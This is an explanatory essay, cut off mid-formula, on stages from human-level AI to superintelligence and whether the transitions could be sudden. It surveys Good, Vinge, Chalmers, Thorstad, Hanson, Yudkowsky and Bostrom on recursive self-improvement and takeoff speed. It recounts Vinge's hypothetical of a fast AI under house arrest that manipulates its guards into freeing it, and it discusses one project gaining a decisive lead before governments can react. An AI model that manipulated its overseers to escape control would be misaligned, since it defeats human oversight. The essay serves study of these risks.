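# Stages beyond human-level AI and whether jumps between them are expected

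## What human level, a stage and a jump mean

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means an AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) means an AI far better than humans at virtually all of them. People who forecast AI divide the large gap between the two into stages. A stage is a named threshold that depends on what the AI can do or whom it can replace. For example, one stage is reached when an AI can do the work of every programmer at an AI company, and a much later one when an AI outdoes whole organisations of experts.

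Forecasters disagree about how to define these stages, whether moving from one to the next mostly takes time and more computing power or requires a new invention, and whether the move would be sudden. Suddenness matters to the fear that AI could take power from humans, because a government with ten years to notice a dangerous system has more options than one with ten days. A fair part of the disagreement is about words. Two people can accept the same facts about a machine and still give very different answers because they have different humans, or different kinds of jump, in mind.

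### Which humans

The lowest common bar for human-level AI is the median adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking this by giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tasks cover ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and the AI's result on each is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. An AI above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample.

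Even that second AI might fall well short of an expert. In a sample of a thousand people, the person at the 99th percentile ranks about tenth and is unlikely to be one of the world's leading mathematicians. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

Raising the bar to expert level in every field is odd in a different way, because nobody is an expert at everything and the standard therefore combines the abilities of many people. An AI that equalled a competent surgeon, a competent tax lawyer and a competent organic chemist would already be unlike any person alive, and one that equalled the best expert in every field would be even more so. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a well-educated individual and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge and skills of all such individuals.

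The wording of a survey question can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap reflects a real difference, since automating labour also requires somebody to deploy the machines. But a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the gap looks like an effect of the phrasing. Neither date is much use as a forecast now, because the 2047 date was already thirteen years earlier than the equivalent median in the 2022 survey.

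At the top of the range, Genewein and colleagues reserve "ASI" for a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with only the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. Without some limit on the experts' technology, the standard would rise as tools improved, and in the extreme case the experts could build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

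Forecasters who agree about an AI's capabilities can still disagree about how long it took to get from AGI to ASI, because they define the two differently. Suppose an AI matches the median adult at every cognitive task in year 0, a typical professional in each field in year 2, the best expert in each field in year 4 and large organisations of experts in year 6. If ASI means matching large organisations, a forecaster who equates AGI with the median adult reports six years, and one who equates it with the best expert reports two. A third, who also starts from the best expert but counts anything clearly better than the best individual as ASI, might report a few months.

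Some critics would drop the human yardstick. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is not a fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to add up the results. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that humans are truly general, and would measure an AI by whether it can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. These are good objections to "human-level" as a single number, but they are weaker against a stage defined by a job. Whether an AI company could dismiss its programmers and carry on as before is a messy question, but it can be answered without a theory of general intelligence.

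### Why there is no moment of arrival

Real systems don't reach these levels at the same time in every task. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (Toner, 2025) describes models from 2024 that got about half the answers right on a test of PhD-level questions, designed so that a web search would not help. The same models struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for this mix of superhuman ability at some tasks and below-human ability at others.

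Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, put numbers on it. For each task they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average (*z* = 1.99), or roughly the top 3% of people. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, the human average was 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% (*z* = −1.02), roughly the bottom 16%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had *z* scores of 2.29 on AIME 2025 and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1.

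Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both the mathematics and visual tests. Morris and colleagues treat the people behind the mathematics score as experts and those behind the visual score as ordinary test-takers. The two comparisons therefore use different standards of human performance, and a longer list of benchmarks would probably mix more.

The summary measure, the jaggedness index, is the standard deviation of a model's *z*-scores across tasks. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models, but this is only a demonstration because it covers just two tasks. The index also misses differences between scores far above human level, because the method caps *z* at a limit such as 3 to keep extreme scores from dominating the result. A model above the cap on every task therefore gets a jaggedness of zero, even if it is barely above the cap on one task and a thousand times better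 than any human on another.

The same paper offers a more useful picture, a floor with spikes above it. The floor is the level a system reaches on everything, and it determines the system's level of AGI. By this measure, an AI reaches human level when its weakest ability matches the median adult's. Its other abilities will have reached that level earlier and kept improving, and Genewein and colleagues likewise say that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks. One could instead date human level by the AI's average ability, or by the first few professions it can fill. These dates might be years apart, so even someone who knew the whole future could not give a single date for human-level AI.

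Closing the last gap in an AI's abilities may have an effect out of proportion to the gap's size. An AI that can do everything in a research job except remember what it did last week still needs a human colleague. Fixing its memory would remove that need, even if nine-tenths of its ability profile stayed the same. Morris and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis about labour markets, that a very jagged AI is likely to complement workers, whereas a smoother one may have little effect until it becomes cheaper than people and then replace them quickly.

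It also assumes that the gaps close, which Toner thinks people take too much for granted. Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and slower in work like business strategy, where it may take years to tell good decisions from bad ones. Some jobs depend on knowledge scattered among colleagues and out-of-date documents. Others involve adversaries who try to make the AI fail, or require manual work. The usual reply is that once AI can automate AI research, it will fix its own weaknesses. Toner accepts that this may be right, but asks which abilities will arrive first and how far apart, because a lot can happen in between.

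### Takeoff and what drives it

Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from about human level to far above it. In the plainest use, a takeoff is fast or slow according to how long it lasts. Many writers, however, have used "slow" to mean smooth, and a smooth takeoff can be short. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that on a smooth path, useful AI arrives early and can help build the next AI, so the whole path may take less calendar time than one with a single late leap.

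Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. This can happen without a program rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues, for example, count AI that creates or curates training data for its successors, though they expect the largest effects if AI takes over AI research completely. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability driven by this loop. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

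Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method gets the same result from a third of the computation, effective compute triples with the same chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year, and they warn that every factor is uncertain.

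### Three things people call a jump

A jump may mean a lot of progress in little calendar time, a lot of progress from little extra input, or the arrival of a new kind of ability. Any one of these can happen without the others.

Suppose a company's models gain ten points on some test for every tenfold increase in effective compute, which normally takes a year. One year the company raises far more money than usual, buys ten times as many chips as planned, and gains twenty points. This is a jump in time, but the gain per unit of input is the same as usual, and anyone who knew about the chip order could have predicted the result.

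Now suppose the company cannot buy any chips for a year, but its researchers find a training method ten times as efficient. The model gains its usual ten points, so the year looks ordinary on a chart of scores against dates. Because the company made that progress on the same hardware, it is a jump relative to chips, but not relative to effective compute, which already includes the efficiency of the method. A claim about progress from "the same inputs" therefore means little unless it specifies which inputs.

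Real cases are harder to classify, as with Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, which scored higher than the company's earlier trend predicted. Google attributed this to more computing power and more organisational investment, according to "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (Decrypt, October 2026). That would make it a jump in time only. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because if AI did part of the research, its labour was another input that a count of chips and staff would miss.

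A jump in the third sense, a new kind of ability, can appear while every underlying trend stays smooth. For example, if a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps in a task that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 |
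| 95% | 8% | about 14 |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 693 |

As the AI's success rate on individual steps rises from 90% to 99%, it goes from almost never finishing the task to finishing it about 60% of the time. Somebody who tests only finished tasks would see this nine-point gain as a sudden new ability. The last column is a simple version of what forecasters call a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that length about ten times as long. In real work, unlike in this model, a worker who notices a mistake can often fix it, so an AI that learns to catch its own errors could improve faster than the table suggests.

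Something like this happened with language models. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in smaller models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023, as Sarma and colleagues recount, that the abruptness may come from the scoring. When researchers replaced right-or-wrong marks with a measure of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, the sharp transitions became smooth, predictable improvement.

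Such jumps are real. An employer who needs the whole 50-step job done has no use for an AI that completes only most of the steps, and may switch from hiring people to running software after a small increase in reliability. Because the underlying improvement is smooth, people who track it can anticipate the switch.

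## 1965 to 2010: the first stages and the argument from self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the remark into an argument. An ultraintelligent machine, on Good's definition, can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The rest takes only a few lines:

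1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The last line skips a step, which the philosopher David Chalmers supplied in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is among the machines that people can design. A machine that can improve on anything people can design can therefore design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

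Even with that step, the argument shows only that each machine could be better than the last, by an unspecified amount and after an unspecified time. An explosion requires large gains at short intervals, and Good gives no reason in these few lines to expect either. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

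Good's definition of ultraintelligence is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that far surpasses everyone at everything is already well above human level, but the argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. A system that was excellent at AI research and poor at law and medicine would be enough, and somebody would presumably build it earlier. If the self-improvement loop works at all, it should start before Good's stage, and ultraintelligence would be one of its results.

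### Faster minds and better minds

A machine could "far surpass" humans by having a human-like mind that runs faster or by having a better kind of mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called the first "weak superhumanity" and the second "strong superhumanity", though he admitted that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years of experience without reaching a single human insight.

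Weak superhumanity would still be formidable. A human-like mind running a million times faster than ours would live through a year in about 32 seconds. Vinge imagined such a mind held under house arrest by guards who think at human speed. He had little doubt that it would eventually give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

Once somebody has a human-level program, running it on faster chips is enough for weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity takes a better design, but a fast human-like mind could work on that design itself. A fast dog could not, so the dog example shows the limits of speed for minds that start out unable to do the research. It is much weaker evidence about a mind that starts out as a competent AI researcher.

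In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI takes over the research. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Physical limits would stop this long before the end. Chalmers treats a speed explosion as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, and *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) also distinguishes the two. In Vinge's terms, a pure speed explosion would produce only weak superhumanity, however fast it was.

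Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, largely by extrapolating from steady progress in computer hardware. He thought its arrival might well surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". That would be a jump relative to inputs, but Vinge supports it mainly by analogy with the rise of humankind and doesn't explain why a small adjustment should have so large an effect. He gives a more specific account of how the forecast could fail, in which hardware progress levels off in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the design work needed to sustain it, and the intellectual runaway never starts.

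### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers replaced Good's single threshold with three stages. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
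2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Every line of the argument also has the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. If AI took twenty-five years to get from the average person to beyond the cleverest one, and another twenty-five to reach superintelligence, every premise would be true. Chalmers thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the last step, but deliberately left it out of the argument. So a person can fully accept this version of the intelligence explosion without expecting a jump.

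Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years.

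The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more detailed scan only gives a more faithful copy of the same mind. Faster chips would make the copy weakly superhuman, but Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as intelligence, so AI+ would require another method. The emulated people might help find it, especially if there were many of them and they worked quickly.

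Machine learning looks more promising, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Chalmers also expected hand-written programs and artificial evolution to be extendible. If the method that first reaches human level is extendible, researchers can reach the next stage with more time and effort. Otherwise the next stage requires a new invention, and trends in the old method cannot be used to predict when that will come.

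It is hard to tell in advance how far a method extends. With more training, a system that learns only by imitating human work might match the best people in every field but not get much further, because it would run out of better work to imitate. Cost is another limit. If each improvement costs ten times as much as the one before, the method is extendible in principle, but after a few rounds nobody can afford to extend it. Chalmers's definition excludes such cases by requiring that improvement be easy, but it leaves open whether any actual method qualifies.

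### When the gains run out

The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every AIₙ can build an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, then enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. Chalmers notes that δ should be a ratio, such as 10%, because otherwise the steps might never add up to superintelligence.

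All of this rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A designer that is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor can then produce a system 10% better than anything its predecessor could have produced. The thesis only has to hold until superintelligence is reached. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, steps of 10% get there in 49 generations.

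Chalmers also describes how the induction could fail. A 10% increase might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this with steady gains and with gains that shrink more slowly, equal to 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%). The starting level is 1.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains halve each time | Gains are 10% ÷ generation number |
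|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

With steady gains, growth never stops. When the gains halve each generation, every machine is still better than its creator, but the total (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 and so on) levels off about 21% above the start, which is less than three steady gains would produce. Growth in the last column has no ceiling, but it is too slow to call an explosion. Doubling takes about 620 generations, and growing a hundredfold takes some 60 billion billion.

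The table also doesn't show how long each generation takes. At one generation a year, 49 generations of steady 10% gains take about half a century, and at one a month they take about four years. The proportionality thesis doesn't imply any particular pace, so Chalmers separately assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the exact conditions under which capability would reach infinity at a finite date. The gains must add up without limit, and the times taken by successive generations must shrink so fast that their sum is finite. If every generation takes at least a week, for example, this cannot happen, however large the gains. Capability could still grow faster than any exponential, and Ord regards this as the default form of explosive growth once a model includes the time each generation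 takes.

Another difficulty is that the percentages depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the induction works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one. He suggests replacing general intelligence in the argument with an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Other abilities would then rise to the extent that they correlate with programming, or with the capacity to build systems that have them. This version suits jagged AI rather well, and it allows for an explosion in programming that leaves some other abilities roughly unchanged.

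### What could block the path

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles mean that no self-amplifying ability exists, perhaps because humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence, can't quite build anything more intelligent than themselves, or would get diminishing returns. Chalmers thinks it implausible that humans are near the limit, since it would be a coincidence if evolution had recently reached it, but he takes diminishing returns more seriously. Correlation obstacles arise when an ability such as programming grows explosively but the abilities people care about do not grow with it.

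The third group consists of defeaters, which leave the capacity intact but stop anyone from using it. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People may decide not to build AI+ or may stop others from building it, and AI+ systems may conclude that creating a successor is not in their interests. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, though far from certain. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

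In a footnote, Chalmers acknowledges that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as a lack of capacity. Suppose an AI knows how to build its successor but would need more chips than exist. If the shortage is a defeater, the argument is still sound, because its conclusion is only that there will be superintelligence if there are no defeaters. But then someone could accept the argument and still expect AI to stay at the same level for decades.

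### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The proportionality thesis attracted little attention at first. In a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it. The philosopher David Thorstad took it up in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That is an extraordinary claim, so it needs strong evidence, and Thorstad finds very little in the published arguments.

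Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis is thin. It is mostly a comparison between Alan Turing and an average human: Turing's design abilities were greater by a relatively small amount, but Turing designed a computer and the average human did not. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that the comparison conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than Turing and designed no computers. Both points seem right. Thorstad similarly argues that the takeoff model the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014 rests on a misreading of the history of computer hardware.

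Thorstad begins his positive case by observing that good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that giving the research to AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher.

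But progress can still speed up if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty, as the chip figures illustrate. From 1971 to 2014 there were about 21 doublings, so an eighteen-fold fall in productivity means that each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. Solomonoff assumed that AI does all the research and works twice as fast after every doubling. Research capacity would then grow much faster than the work required, and a doubling that took two years would be followed by one of about fourteen months and then one of about eight. Thorstad's own evidence of diminishing returns is therefore compatible with a speed explosion.

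*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a formal condition of this kind. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the evidence is inconclusive on whether real AI research meets such a condition.

Chips also show why bottlenecks are the more serious objection. A new generation of chips requires factories, machinery and energy as well as ideas, and faster thinking does not speed up physical steps such as the setting of concrete. Thorstad points out that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast.

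This limit rules out runaway growth for as long as the bottleneck lasts. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year, which is enough to catch a government unprepared. If half the work could not be sped up, the limit would be a factor of two, and few people would call that an explosion. For software research, the obvious bottleneck is computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that whether this bottleneck would prevent an explosion depends heavily on how far additional research labour can substitute for computing power.

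Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chip of 1972 had 3,500 transistors and the best of 2022 had 114 billion, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers's problem of scale therefore applies to critics of the argument as well as its defenders, because anyone who claims that intelligence has grown slowly must also define it.

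The most direct reply is Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the singularity*, which separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also use evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model to argue that the growth the strong version requires is plausible. The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but a fast, dangerous rise in capability as credible. This gives up part of what Good claimed. It also makes Thorstad's case partly irrelevant for anyone who worries about a tenfold increase in a few years, rather than growth by orders of magnitude without a pause.

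The reply relies on the model's default assumption that doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that copies of one system, unlike newly hired colleagues, don't bring ideas and training of their own. Kirk-Giannini answered with the example of an imaginary star researcher called Ava. A laboratory that keeps hiring engineers has to settle for weaker ones, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original, can retrain, and can work on a different problem.

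The commenter accepted this for a couple of copies, but thought that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" where everyone had the same blind spots. An intelligence explosion would involve a very large company of Avas, so its progress depends heavily on how easily they could learn to disagree with one another.

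## 2008 to 2014: takeoff speed and decisive advantage

Good and Chalmers argued that AI might go far beyond humans, but said little about whether one project would get there alone. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debate that question in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts mostly from late 2008. "Foom" is their slang for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

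### A few insights or thousands of small ones

Hanson begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. UberTool sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why anyone who doubts it should believe the same story about a small team with an AI.

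The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better tools, including better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Although Engelbart was right about the technology and years ahead of almost everyone, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a few more insights would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small insights that usually come from a large community of builders and users.

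Yudkowsky answered that it matters how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better text editor did not make Engelbart's team more intelligent, whereas an AI that improves its own design can use the improved mind on the next problem. He used the human brain as a precedent, and Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that our ancestors kept pulling away from chimpanzees because useful genes in one species did not spread to the other. Knowledge does spread between countries, and China was growing faster than Australia because it could easily import what others had already worked out.

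Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead, and Yudkowsky accepted them all. The lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller if competitors share standards, buy parts from one another or can find out what the others are doing. Hanson thought that leaks of information had kept the gaps small in farming and industry, and would probably do so again. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to differ too much in design to easily use each other's improvements. The rapid progress of open-source chess programs later moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

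Hanson thought economic growth could speed up suddenly. He counted four earlier transitions to faster growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and suggested that another might take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to month, compared with roughly every fifteen years now. In his main scenario, companies run software copies of human brains, so they can turn computers into skilled workers almost immediately. Growth would jump enormously, but no one project would necessarily be far ahead, so a person can expect a sudden change for the world without expecting one project to gain a sudden lead.

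This dispute rested on a disagreement about method. Hanson distrusted new theories about unfamiliar things and preferred what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases. For example, you can predict when you'll finish your Christmas shopping better by recalling when you finished last year than by imagining this year's trips in detail. Yudkowsky replied that this works when the new case resembles the old ones. A trend in computer chips measured while human engineers did the work may not hold once the engineers are programs running on those chips. People also choose different past cases and get different answers, and there is no obvious way to settle which choice is right. Both worries seem justified, which is part of why the debate ended without agreement.

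### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* was Yudkowsky's attempt to make the dispute more precise. He uses "return on cognitive reinvestment" to mean how much more ability an AI gains by using its abilities to improve AI, and how soon it can reinvest that gain. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

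In the first self-sustaining artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled about every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The equivalent delay for AI is the time it takes to put an improvement to use. A new chip factory takes years to build, but a change to a program might take an hour. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if all the gains are reinvested, far more than one that returns a hundredfold once a year.

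Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 and each round of improvement yields less than the last. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI speeds up the world economy much as Hanson expected. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above 1 and the delays are short, so a single AI can improve enormously before it needs new factories.

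He cites human evolution as evidence of large returns. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

The growth of the brain supports the same conclusion. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been of little value, more efficient wiring should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Evolution is also very inefficient. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a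 species, and takes about 768 generations to do so in a population of 100,000. Yudkowsky concludes that if such a crude process kept making progress, an intelligent designer who could reinvest the gains should do much better.

This is decent evidence against the view that each small gain in intelligence always requires exponentially more effort, but weaker evidence for an explosion. Competition among early humans probably came to depend increasingly on brains, so selection for intelligence may have become much stronger over time. Yudkowsky accepts this, but notes that natural selection can't reliably spread mutations with tiny benefits, so the returns cannot have fallen too far. Some of the human advantage may also be a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. An AI that learns from human writing already has most of that gain and cannot get it again.

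The fossil record also has no evidence about intelligence above human level. Yudkowsky, like Chalmers, sees no reason why progress should suddenly get harder just above that level. But that view doesn't give a value for *k*, and he treats the problem as open, asking each side to say which growth curves it thinks history has already ruled out.

### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence and speeds of takeoff

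Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, turned these arguments into a general account of takeoff. He describes three forms of superintelligence:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
- **Collective superintelligence** combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing organisation. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is an Einstein, it would have 700,000 of them.
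- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, by at least as much as humans are cleverer than chimpanzees or dolphins.

Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity roughly match speed and quality superintelligence. A company with human-level software can get past human level in speed by using faster chips, and in collective ability by running more copies. Bostrom thinks it is less clear that computing power alone would improve quality, and some problems may need quality because they can't be divided into parts. For example, an office building full of hack writers probably couldn't have written *In Search of Lost Time*, which was the work of a single genius. However, an AI with any one of the three forms could eventually build the other two.

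Bostrom measures takeoff against two fixed baselines. The human baseline is a representative adult with the information and technology available in a developed country in 2014, and takeoff starts when an AI reaches it. The civilisation baseline is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity at that time. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond the civilisation baseline. During takeoff, the AI may reach a crossover, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does.

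He then sorts takeoffs by how long this takes:

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do | Projects taking off at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train experts, negotiate treaties, try policies and replace them | Probably several |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply institutions and systems that already exist | One or several |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Carry out plans made in advance, at most | Almost certainly one |

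A three-year takeoff is moderate on this scale. A takeoff that took decades for each step, as Chalmers allowed, would be slow. Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is possible but the least likely of the three.

### The formula for the rate of improvement

Bostrom supports this with a short formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate at which intelligence grows is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Some choice of recalcitrance will fit any observed rate of progress, so predictions have to come from assumptions about how *O* and *R* change as the AI improves.

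Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year. If effort and recalcitrance both stay constant, intelligence grows linearly:

d*I*/d*t* = 1, so *I* = 1 + *t*

Now suppose the AI does the research, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, while recalcitrance still stays constant. Growth is exponential:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*, so *I* = e^*t*

Finally, suppose that recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, with *R* = 1/*I*. Each unit of effort then achieves more at the same time as the effort grows:

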